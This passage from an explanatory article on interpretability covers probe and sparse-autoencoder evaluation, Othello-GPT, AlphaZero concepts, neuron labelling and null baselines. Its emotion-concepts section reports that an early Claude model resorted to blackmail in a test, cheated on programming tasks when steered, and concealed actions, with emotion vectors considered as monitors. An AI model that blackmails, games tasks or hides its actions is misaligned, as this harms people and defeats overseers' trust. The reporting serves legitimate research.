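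The chance level depends on the number of dimensions and the number of entries. In their experiments on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues used dictionaries of 73,728 entries for activations with 2,304 numbers. For these sizes, the same calculation gives a best random match of only about 0.09. But the calculation treats all directions as equally likely, and real activations vary far more along some directions than others, which can raise the chance level. Measuring the level is therefore safer than assuming it. *PhysSAE*, for example, compares the similarity between two trained dictionaries with the similarity between two random ones of the same size.

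A match can also be far above chance and still be poor. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 small autoencoders on artificial data and found a median best cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7. No autoencoder recovered the full dictionary at the test's threshold of 0.95. At a threshold of 0.5, at least half of the matches would have counted as successes.

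### Black and white, or mine and yours

A concept list can also cover the right subject but divide it into the wrong concepts. The clearest known case comes from Othello, a two-player board game on 64 squares. Players take turns placing discs, one playing black and the other white. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

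In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves, such as "E3", and never a board or the rules. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorized games don't explain this result, because another copy, trained without any game that began with one particular move of the four possible openings, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

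To find out whether the model kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. This was the natural list, since it describes what a person looking at the board would see. Linear probes, which compute weighted sums, never got the error rate below 20%, compared with 27–29% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, got it down to 1.7%, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

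Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, examined the same trained model with a different list of concepts. They classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player about to move. Every black disc is therefore "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. A linear probe for these concepts had an error rate of 0.4% at the best layer. In the same tests, the linear probe for black and white had an error rate of 25%.

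| Categories | Type of probe | Lowest error, Li and colleagues | Lowest error, Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| black, white, empty | linear | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| black, white, empty | nonlinear | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| mine, yours, empty | linear | not tested | 0.4% |

The two lists carry the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is, but a linear probe can't convert one into the other. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let $s$ be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when $m$ and $s$ are equal. A linear probe for "black" has to make $w_1 m + w_2 s + b$ positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two cases in which the disc is black require

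$$w_1 + w_2 + b > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad -w_1 - w_2 + b > 0,$$

and adding them gives $b > 0$. The two cases in which it is white require

$$w_1 - w_2 + b < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad -w_1 + w_2 + b < 0,$$

which gives $b < 0$. No choice of weights satisfies all four. A nonlinear probe can combine $m$ and $s$ in other ways, so it can find black and white in a network that stores only "mine", "yours" and whose turn it is.

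The relative code also suits the task better. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the model has to play black and white in turn. When the squares are labeled "mine" and "yours", the rule for a legal move is the same for both players, so the model can use the same calculations on every turn.

Low probe error alone would not show that the model uses these categories. Nanda and colleagues therefore took a square that was "yours", added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations, and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.10 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed, compared with 2.7 without the change. Some of the model's components also responded only to the current player's moves, or only to the opponent's, which is further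 evidence for the relative code.

Using a more complicated method of editing activations, Li and colleagues had shown that the board representation influenced the model's moves, and that conclusion still held. But their conclusion that the representation wasn't linear turned out to depend on the list of concepts. The linear probe had failed because of the categories "black" and "white", though the failure seemed to reveal a property of the network.

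Even the moderate success of the linear probe for black and white was misleading. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the board from who had placed each disc, ignoring later colour changes, and got 80% of squares right. The probe got 74% in Garg's tests, so its accuracy was no evidence that the model had computed which discs changed colour. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" got 99%, compared with 81% for the same simple method.

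The second list also left out some of what was in the model. Nanda and colleagues found another linear feature, for discs that had just changed colour, and found that late in the game the model often computed legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. They suspect that the model has simpler shortcuts for nearly full boards, which neither list describes.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

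In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) asked whether human concepts appear in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. They took some concepts from the scoring formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, such as king safety, piece mobility and the total score. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, including forks, pins and features of pawn structure.

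Each concept was a function that computes a value for any chess position, so the correct answer was always known. McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 human games and trained linear probes at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training. They penalised the probes for using many activations and scored them on positions not used for fitting. As a control, they also trained probes directly on the board position that AlphaZero receives as input, to show what the network's own computation added. In a second control, they trained probes to predict random numbers, to show how well a probe could do with a meaningless target.

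They could predict many concepts from the activations better than from the input. For example, after ten layers in a well-trained network, the probes accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's total score. Many concepts became easier to predict at about the same point in training, and a second training run gave similar results.

Because McGrath and colleagues had fixed their list of concepts, the failures are visible too. Probes for the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop did poorly everywhere, and a few other concepts scored close to zero. Many of the failures involved pawns. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the limit on the number of activations may have hurt these concepts most, since a position usually has more pawns than other pieces. A low score can therefore result from the probe's limits as well as from the network.

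The probe's mistakes were the most informative result. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where its prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. The prediction was too favourable to White in 12 of these, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to include that threat, because its search looks ahead until an exchange of pieces is over. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to account for what comes next. The probe had found something close to Stockfish's score but different in an understandable way, and reporting only the best match would have hidden the difference.

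McGrath and colleagues say that no score threshold establishes that a concept is definitely present, and that the network may compute something that only correlates with the human concept. Testing on new positions doesn't rule this out, because the two would be correlated there as well. The researchers also call the choice of Stockfish 8 arbitrary, since another program or version would have supplied somewhat different concepts. Their list could contain only concepts that people already had. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) later searched AlphaZero for concepts without using such a list.

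### A list of 171 emotions

For language models, the list is harder to draw up, because no formula computes whether a passage involves desperation. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They chose emotions because these seem to influence the model's behaviour as an assistant more often than other human states, such as hunger. They listed 171 varied emotion words, including "happy", "calm" and "desperate".

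They had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, about 205,000 stories in all, and recorded its activations as it processed them. The vector for an emotion was the average activation over its own stories minus the average over all emotions:

$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{j=1}^{171} \bar{h}_j$$

They then removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text, because these had sometimes influenced the results.

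This calculation produces a vector for any word on the list. It would also have produced 171 vectors from a list of 171 professions or kinds of weather, so the existence of a "desperate" vector is not evidence of anything. The evidence has to come from tests on other material. In one test, a user said they had taken some amount of Tylenol, a painkiller, and the researchers varied only the number. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. A vector that only tracked the vocabulary of frightening stories would probably not respond this way.

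Another test compared the vectors with the model's preferences among 64 activities. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with preference at 0.71. With 64 independent activities, the best of 171 unrelated vectors would reach about 0.33 by chance, and the real chance level is higher because the activities came in eight groups of similar ones. Steering provides better evidence. When Sofroniew and colleagues added 35 of the vectors to the activations while the model was processing an activity, the vectors that had correlated most strongly with preference also changed preference the most. Steering also affected misbehaviour. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, an early version of the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs of a test designed to elicit it. Adding the "desperate" vector raised that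 rate and adding the "calm" vector lowered it.

These results support the claim that the model has directions related to emotion concepts and that changing them affects its behavior. They don't show that emotions are the categories the model itself uses to sort situations. Sofroniew and colleagues say they don't mean to suggest that emotions have a special status, and that similar methods could extract many other concepts.

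Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes instead that the model may represent situations, such as having few options left or being watched, and that the emotion vectors may respond because people describe such situations in emotional language. The 171 vectors would then capture only part of a richer structure, and a monitor based on them would miss anything orthogonal to all of them. Peiris notes that Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, used emotion vectors on some kinds of misbehaviour but gave no emotion results for episodes in which the model concealed what it had done.

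Adding the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more on programming tasks, sometimes with no sign of desperation in its writing. Peiris takes this as evidence that desperation isn't the real cause, while Anthropic concludes that an emotion vector can influence behaviour without showing in the text. The result fits both accounts, since a desperate person can cheat calmly. Peiris suggests applying the emotion vectors to the concealment episodes to see whether they activate at all. A more direct comparison would repeat what Nanda and colleagues did for Othello by making a second list, of situations, extracting its vectors in the same way, and testing which list's vectors better predict and change the model's behaviour.

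### The case for fixed lists

The Othello comparison was possible only because both groups had stated their categories and scored them in the same way. Feldhus and Kopf warn about fixed lists, but they also call datasets labelled by people invaluable for controlled experiments. If researchers could choose new words for every network, they couldn't tell whether two networks differed or only the descriptions did.

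A fixed list also stops researchers from rewording a failed guess, as some of Wason's students did. If "number of pawns on the bishop's colour" is on the list and no probe can predict it, the failure goes into the results. To correct for multiple comparisons, researchers also need to know how many hypotheses they tried. That number is easy to count with a list, but unknown when someone looks through examples until a description comes to mind.

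Scoring can be exact when the list is complete. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses artificial activations built from known directions. It pairs dictionary entries with true directions one to one, so no entry counts as a match for two directions, and it also measures how many entries track a distinct direction. No complete list is known for real networks, so exact scores there measure only how well the features fit the list used.

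These advantages depend on the researcher fixing the list first. Garg recommends that researchers also state in advance which baseline a probe has to beat, and report several where no single one is obviously right. In Othello, for example, a method that uses only each square's position and the number of moves played gets 62% right. The linear probe for black and white looks respectable compared with that method, but poor compared with the method that uses information about who placed each disc.

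## Labels written after the examples have been seen

When no concept on a list fits a feature well, a researcher can write a new label. But she writes it after seeing which texts activate the feature, so she may choose words that fit those texts even if they don't describe the feature in general.

Large dictionaries have far too many features for people to label by hand. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills and colleagues at OpenAI gave the job to GPT-4, which labelled about 307,000 neurons in a version of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. Most later methods follow the same steps:

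1. Run the network on a large body of text and keep the short passages that activate the feature most.
2. Show a language model some of these passages, with the feature's strength at each token, and ask it for a short description of what the feature responds to.
3. Give only that description to a language model acting as a judge, ask it to predict where the feature is active in other passages, and compare its predictions with the real activations.

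The result of the third step is the label's auto-interpretability score.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues scored labels by simulation. The judge predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score measures how well these predictions correlate with the real strengths.

Suppose a feature responds to colour words, and to "blue" most of all. In the sentence "The blue door faced a red wall near the sea", its strength is 10 on "blue", 4 on "red" and zero on the other eight words. A judge might make these predictions from three possible labels:

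| Label | Predicted for "blue" | Predicted for "red" | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word "blue" | 10 | 0 | 0.92 |
| colour words | 10 | 10 | 0.90 |
| colour words, "blue" most strongly | 10 | 5 | 0.996 |

The label that misses "red" scores slightly higher than "colour words". If two more of the ten words were colours with a strength of 4, "colour words" would score higher, at 0.85 to 0.82. The score therefore depends on which passages are in the test. The passages that activate this feature most will mainly contain "blue", so a test that relies on them favours the label that is too narrow.

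Simulation also takes a lot of compute, because the judge produces a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo et al., 2024) used yes-or-no questions, which take less. In detection, the judge is given whole passages and predicts which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are highlighted, and the judge predicts whether the feature is active on them.

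The two tests catch different mistakes. If a feature is active on commas in passages about ships, the label "ships" will do well in detection, because the judge only has to recognise the topic. It should do badly in fuzzing, where the highlighted commas have nothing to do with ships. Both tests are easy to pass if the inactive passages come from random texts. The label "ships" would then separate active from inactive passages well, even for a feature that responds only to shipwrecks.

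GPT-4's labels for GPT-2's neurons mostly scored poorly. According to *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, they captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7% of the total. A low score can mean that the neuron has no simple description, that GPT-4 missed it, or that the judge used a good label badly.

### High scores and other texts

A feature's strongest examples omit both its weak activations and the places where the concept is present but the feature is inactive. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested for the errors these omissions can hide, using GPT-4 labels that had scored especially well in simulation. For the label "days of the week", this means checking whether text about days of the week activates the neuron and whether the text that activates it is about days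 of the week. Even these labels were unreliable, with an average F1 of only about 0.56. When the researchers intervened on the neurons, they found little or no sign that the model used them for the concepts in their labels.

The choice of text can also produce a convincing but wrong label. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) describes this problem in BERT, an early language model. For each of several datasets, the researchers collected the sentences that activated individual neurons most. A neuron's top sentences from one dataset often had an obvious theme, but its top sentences from another dataset had a different, equally obvious theme. A researcher with only one of the datasets would have labeled the neuron confidently and had no reason to doubt the label.

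Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the datasets, each of which covers a narrow range of possible English sentences. Sentences from one dataset tend to lie close together in activation space, and a neuron's top examples come from whichever group lies furthest along its direction. Testing a label on held-out sentences from the same dataset doesn't reveal the problem, because those sentences come from the same narrow range. The researchers recommended testing labels on several datasets.

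### Forty features and a near-chance result

A single feature's examples can change in kind even a little way down the ranking. In June 2026, *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels* described a test on 40 features from a dictionary for Gemma 3, an open language model from Google. A language model wrote one set of labels from the five passages that activated each feature most. It wrote two more sets from descriptions of the activations in those passages, written by a network that translates activations into sentences. A judge scored all 120 labels on the passages ranked sixth to fifteenth, mixed with passages that activated other features.

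All three sets of labels scored close to chance in both detection and fuzzing. With 20 passages per feature, each set's average came from 800 judgements, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the low scores. A third test compared each label's meaning with that of the passages. About 40% of the labels were closer to the passages that didn't activate the feature.

One feature shows how this could happen. Its top three passages were about selling designs on Redbubble, an online marketplace, and one of its labels mentioned Redbubble. Another label described guides to selling products online, and it also fit the fourth passage, which came from a shop that sold honey. But neither label fit the seventh passage, a note about a software fix, or the eighth, an article about an Indian bandit.

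The experimenter later called the split between top and lower examples inadequate, and concluded that either the labels or the scoring methods were "somewhat broken". The results don't distinguish between these, because the experiment included no labels already known to be good. If such labels had also scored near chance, the scoring would have been at fault. Some of these features may also have no short description that covers all 15 passages.

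Labels can also fail because the labeller looks at the wrong part of the text. The same article describes a feature that Anthropic researchers had labelled "say a capital", because a capital city always came right after the token on which the feature was most active. Anyone who read only the text up to that token would have missed the pattern. The researchers had written this label by hand while studying how a model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The article notes that they gave no scores for their labels.

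### A neuron for cats and cars

The best-known dispute over a label concerns neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-classification network from 2014. *Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others, reported that the neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and the neuron became the standard example of polysemanticity. *Zoom In* considered but rejected the idea that these things shared some subtle property, because synthetic images optimised to activate the neuron contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

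In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and the rest of the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, says that networks mostly don't pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Researchers could therefore study neurons directly, without first training sparse autoencoders to untangle them.

The new label for 4e:55 is "V shape". *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on the Chinese technology news site Leiphone, explains how Cammarata's team arrived at it. The network's training images included many cats and dogs, so the program that made the original images added fur and whiskers that weren't needed to activate the neuron. The team changed the program so that its images activated the network more like real photographs do. They also looked for images that made the neuron's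 value as low as possible. V shapes such as fox faces, flames and the jets of water from a fireboat raised the value, while round shapes such as balls and wheels lowered it.

### Discovery or stretched label

"V shape" could be a discovery, or it could be a description loose enough to cover both cats and cars. The test is whether it correctly predicts cases that the old label gets wrong. Choosing the label after seeing the examples doesn't count against it, because researchers always form hypotheses after seeing something.

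The fox face is weak evidence because it looks like a cat's face, so the old label, "cat faces and car fronts", might have predicted it too. Flames and water jets are much better evidence because the old label gives no reason to expect them. The effect of round shapes is also useful because a list of unrelated things that activate a neuron doesn't predict what will suppress it.

These are still mostly positive tests, and V shapes are very common, appearing in shirt collars, open books and forked branches. If most V shapes don't activate the neuron, "V shape" is far too broad a label, even if everything that does activate it contains a V. A researcher could settle this by fixing the label's wording before measuring the neuron's response to a random sample of V shapes. She could also use images on which the two labels disagree, such as a plain V on a white background, or a cat's face from an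 angle that hides its pointed outline. The new label also has to account for the cat legs in the original report.

Cammarata's team went further with another example from *Zoom In*, in which a car detector seemed to feed into a group of dog neurons. According to Leiphone, the team traced the connections and removed some of them to see what changed. They concluded that the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, and that later layers pass this information to separate circuits for cars and dogs. This is stronger support than a new description of the same pictures, because it also explains why the network would connect a car detector to these neurons.

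The more general theory is harder to test. Cammarata attributes most remaining cases of polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first responds to one concept and then comes to respond to related ones during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later to "diy" as well, and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Leiphone gives an example with more steps, from yellow rapeseed flowers to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli.

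With enough steps, a person can connect almost any two things, so a plausible chain is weak evidence. The order in which the responses appear is better evidence. If the theory is right, the neuron should respond only to the first concept in copies of the network saved early in training, and add the offshoots one by one in later copies. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow during training and that the pattern has held everywhere he has looked. A blind test would also help, in which judges see pairs of concepts, some from the same neuron and some from different neurons, and try to tell which pairs come from the same neuron. If they found equally good links for both kinds of pair, finding a link would be no evidence for the theory.

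Cammarata also ran an experiment that could have counted against his interpretation. According to Leiphone, he reduced one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. If networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of space, each of the ten neurons should have responded to a mix of unrelated concepts. Instead, each covered a broader version of a recognisable concept. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten earlier neurons that had each detected curves at a particular angle. This is good evidence about that layer, but a researcher could also stretch a label to cover a mixture and call the concept "broader", so the result depends on how precisely the broad labels predict each neuron's activity.

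Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. A pole is one of the two directions, positive or negative, in which a neuron's value can move. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls the audits preliminary and says that the figures depend on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". For example, one neuron activates strongly on text about the Titanic and weakly on topics that include other voyages and steam engines.

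This 90% and the 1.7% from 2023 measure different things. The older figure required a short label to predict over half of the variation in a neuron's activity, while the newer one counts jobs and allows for offshoots. Better tools and newer models may explain some of the difference, but some of it comes from a more tolerant definition of a match.

Other researchers were unconvinced, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University, who worked on the study by Huang and colleagues, said the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings, and thought the essay made the field look further along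 than it is. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton's objection would apply even if every new label were right, because knowing what activates each neuron is very different from knowing how billions of connections between neurons produce an answer. Potts's objection is more directly about evidence, and answering it requires labels that pass tests on new data.

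### Testing the new neuron labels

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Goodfire published in November, tested descriptions of individual neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that uses only some of its parts for each token. AI agents wrote the descriptions after running experiments on the neurons. Using only a description, a judge could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

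In the most demanding test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced it with values predicted from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. A vague label would probably fail this test, because the model has to run on the predicted values instead of the neuron's real ones.

The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds because random text is an easy comparison and strong activations are rare. If one passage in 1,000 activates a neuron and the judge misclassifies 5% of each kind of passage, fewer than 2% of the passages it picks from ordinary text will actually activate the neuron. Writing text that activates the neuron is a positive test, so it doesn't show whether the label also fits text that leaves the neuron inactive.

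The study does give a good reason to concentrate on strong activations. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's specialised parts to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. If the model hardly uses weak activations, a label that ignores them leaves out little that matters.

It is less clear how far this defence extends to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share of neurons that 23 open models need at each token to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% and the largest 21.5%. The average neuron in the largest model therefore matters at about a fifth of tokens, and a label based on a few top-activating passages describes only a small part of that activity. inneratom-ai has announced a test of Cammarata's 90% figure.

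### Features for reasoning

A researcher can try to disprove a label by looking for text that fits the label but doesn't activate the feature, and for text that activates the feature but doesn't fit the label. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, did this for dictionary features that seem to represent reasoning.

Researchers usually find reasoning features by running a model on texts with and without step-by-step reasoning, then selecting the features whose activations differ most between the two sets. But the texts also differ in style. Written reasoning is full of phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", so a feature that responds only to "wait" could easily be mistaken for a reasoning feature.

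Ma and colleagues counted a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it met three conditions. It had to be much more active on reasoning than on other text, stay inactive on non-reasoning text that contained phrases typical of reasoning, and respond similarly when the reasoning was reworded without changing its logic.

For the first condition, they took 1,000 texts from a collection of reasoning and 1,000 from general web text, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They ranked features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread within each group:

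$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

They kept the top 100 features for each configuration (a combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset). They tested 22 configurations and gave the main results for 14, in which the average $d$ of these features ranged from 0.675 to 1.043. If the activations follow bell curves of equal width, a typical feature at these values is more active on a random reasoning text than on a random web text 68% to 77% of the time. Even the best candidates therefore separated the two kinds of text only moderately well.

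### Why sparsity can favour "wait"

Ma and colleagues also proved a theorem about why sparse autoencoders might pick up the word "wait" more easily than reasoning itself. They imagine that the activations for a piece of reasoning have two parts:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ stands for a cue, such as "wait", that appears in the same form every time. The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies between pieces of reasoning. It is spread randomly and evenly over $k-1$ other directions and has an average squared length of 1.

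They then give the autoencoder a perfect dictionary, with one entry for each of the $k$ directions, all at right angles. This means that the loss splits into a separate problem for each direction. If the activations contain an amount $x$ of a direction, the autoencoder chooses the strength $z$ that minimises

$$(z - x)^2 + \lambda |z|.$$

For positive $x$, setting the derivative $2(z-x)+\lambda$ to zero gives $z = x - \lambda/2$, so the penalty reduces every value above $\lambda/2$ by $\lambda/2$. If $x$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, the best choice is $z = 0$.

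Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.2, so that the cutoff is 0.1. The cue has an amount of 1 and keeps a strength of 0.9. If the rest is spread over 100 directions, the typical amount in each is 0.1, and only about 15% of the total squared length survives. If it is spread over 900 directions, the typical amount is 0.033, and about 0.04% survives. In general, the expected squared length that survives is at most

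$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b},$$

which shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the largest entries.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If all reasoning shared one, the autoencoder would keep it for the same reason it keeps "wait". Whether real models have such a direction is the question at issue. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, and it explains how a feature could separate reasoning from other text without representing reasoning.

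### A few inserted words

To test the second condition, Ma and colleagues found the words and short phrases that activated each candidate most, and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. They tried several methods, such as putting three words at the start, scattering them through the text, or inserting them along with the words that usually came before them. They measured how much the feature's activation rose, again using Cohen's $d$, and classified each feature by the method with the largest effect.

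Between 45% and 90% of the candidates, depending on the configuration, became significantly more active. This range includes effects as small as $d = 0.2$, at which a text with the inserted words activates the feature more than one without them only about 56% of the time. Taking the best result from several methods also makes it more likely that a feature passes by luck. Large effects, with a $d$ of at least 0.8, still occurred for 23% to 66% of candidates, so many supposed reasoning features respond strongly to a few words out of context.

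A feature that responds to "wait" may also respond to other things. The word is evidence that someone is reasoning, so a feature that tracked reasoning might respond to it. Ma and colleagues accept that cues and reasoning often occur together, and say that their results don't rule out features that respond to both.

### Counterexamples for the rest

Some candidate features didn't react to the inserted words, so Ma and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples. They gave it the texts and words that activated a feature most, and it generated a hypothesis about what the feature detected. It then wrote text that fitted the hypothesis but contained no reasoning, and reworded the original reasoning to avoid the hypothesized pattern while keeping the meaning.

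A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at more than half the highest level seen on the original reasoning samples. A reworded piece of reasoning also counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that level. Gemini had up to ten rounds and stopped early if it found at least three counterexamples of each kind.

The researchers tested 248 features this way, and none qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Gemini classified 236 of them, with high confidence, as responding to something else. Many responded to phrases that announce a plan, such as "Let's break down", or to formal openings such as "We are given".

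The result is striking, but the standard is very strict because Gemini could see how the feature responded, keep trying until it found a weakness, and then make the final classification itself. Putting some well-established features through the same procedure would be a useful comparison. If a feature for a simple concept also failed, the result would be more informative about the test than about reasoning.

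The definition also requires a single feature to cover reasoning in all its forms. As Ma and colleagues point out, a model could spread information about reasoning over many features. They searched only the candidates with the largest contrast, a selection method they suspected of favouring surface cues, so a better reasoning feature could exist elsewhere in the dictionary. The experiment does show that contrast alone is poor evidence for the label "reasoning". For many of these features, "phrases that announce a plan" would be a more accurate label.

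### Steering and what it adds

Steering tests whether a feature affects the model's output, which reading examples cannot show. Ma and colleagues steered with three of their top candidates, adding each feature's direction at twice its highest recorded strength. They measured accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Test | No steering | Feature 1053 amplified | Feature 0 amplified | Feature 578 amplified |
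|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| GPQA | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

None of the features improved accuracy. The paper's abstract calls the changes minimal, but steering with feature 1053 cut the GPQA score by almost two thirds. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the steering probably disrupted the model's answers in some general way. This failure doesn't refute the label, because steering too strongly can spoil the output whatever the feature represents.

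Successful steering wouldn't confirm that a feature labeled "reasoning" represents reasoning. According to Ma and colleagues, earlier studies found that amplifying supposed reasoning features makes models reason at greater length and with more confidence. But a feature that only makes the model write "wait" could have the same effect, because after writing that word the model, like people, tends to check the last step or try another approach. Longer reasoning would be expected under either label, so observing it does little to show which is correct.

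A better experiment would separate the two explanations by amplifying the feature while preventing the model from writing "wait" and similar words. If the model still checked its work more often, the feature would be doing more than producing those words. A researcher could also insert "wait" by hand, without amplifying the feature, and see whether that has the same effect as steering.

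## Comparison with a network that has learned nothing

An accurate label doesn't show that a network learned anything, because features of an untrained network can have accurate labels too. To measure how much of a score comes from training, researchers compare it with a null baseline, which is the score the same method gives after they remove or randomise what it is meant to detect. Suppose a probe for "blue" classifies 80% of sentences correctly, and guessing would give 50%. If the same kind of probe gets 78% on an untrained network, training has added only two points.

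Researchers randomise different things depending on their question. McGrath and colleagues tested their chess probes by giving them random numbers to predict. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether training an autoencoder helped by comparing ordinary autoencoders with versions whose dictionaries they left at random values. To test whether the network's own training produced a structure, researchers keep its architecture but randomise its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They then repeat the whole analysis, including training any probes or autoencoders. Simon and Zou's shuffled protein model was a baseline of this kind.

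### The check on saliency maps

The check became well known through work on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most when a network classified an image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, starting with the layers nearest the output, and checked whether the maps changed. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

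Two methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed. Two others, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave almost the same maps however much of the network the researchers had randomised. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. Someone who saw a bird's outline in such a map might conclude that the network had recognised the bird by its shape, but a network that couldn't recognise anything would have produced almost the same map.

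*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the weight test depends on the images and the task. When the images contained several objects and only one determined the correct answer, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for a random network looked different from those for the trained one. A method may therefore fail the original test partly because each image contained only one thing to highlight.

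### Trained and random Pythia models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the check to sparse autoencoders. They took open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and trained separate autoencoders on the activations of five versions of each. The versions differed in their weights and in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the network.

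| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Randomised throughout | random, but fixed for each token | random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights |
| Randomised except embeddings | trained | random, as above |
| Before training | random starting values, fixed for each token | random starting values |
| Noise control | new random numbers every time a token appears | trained |

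The first four versions always give the network the same list of numbers for "blue", but the noise control gives it a different list each time. The activations in the control therefore contain no consistent trace of the word, so any label should fail.

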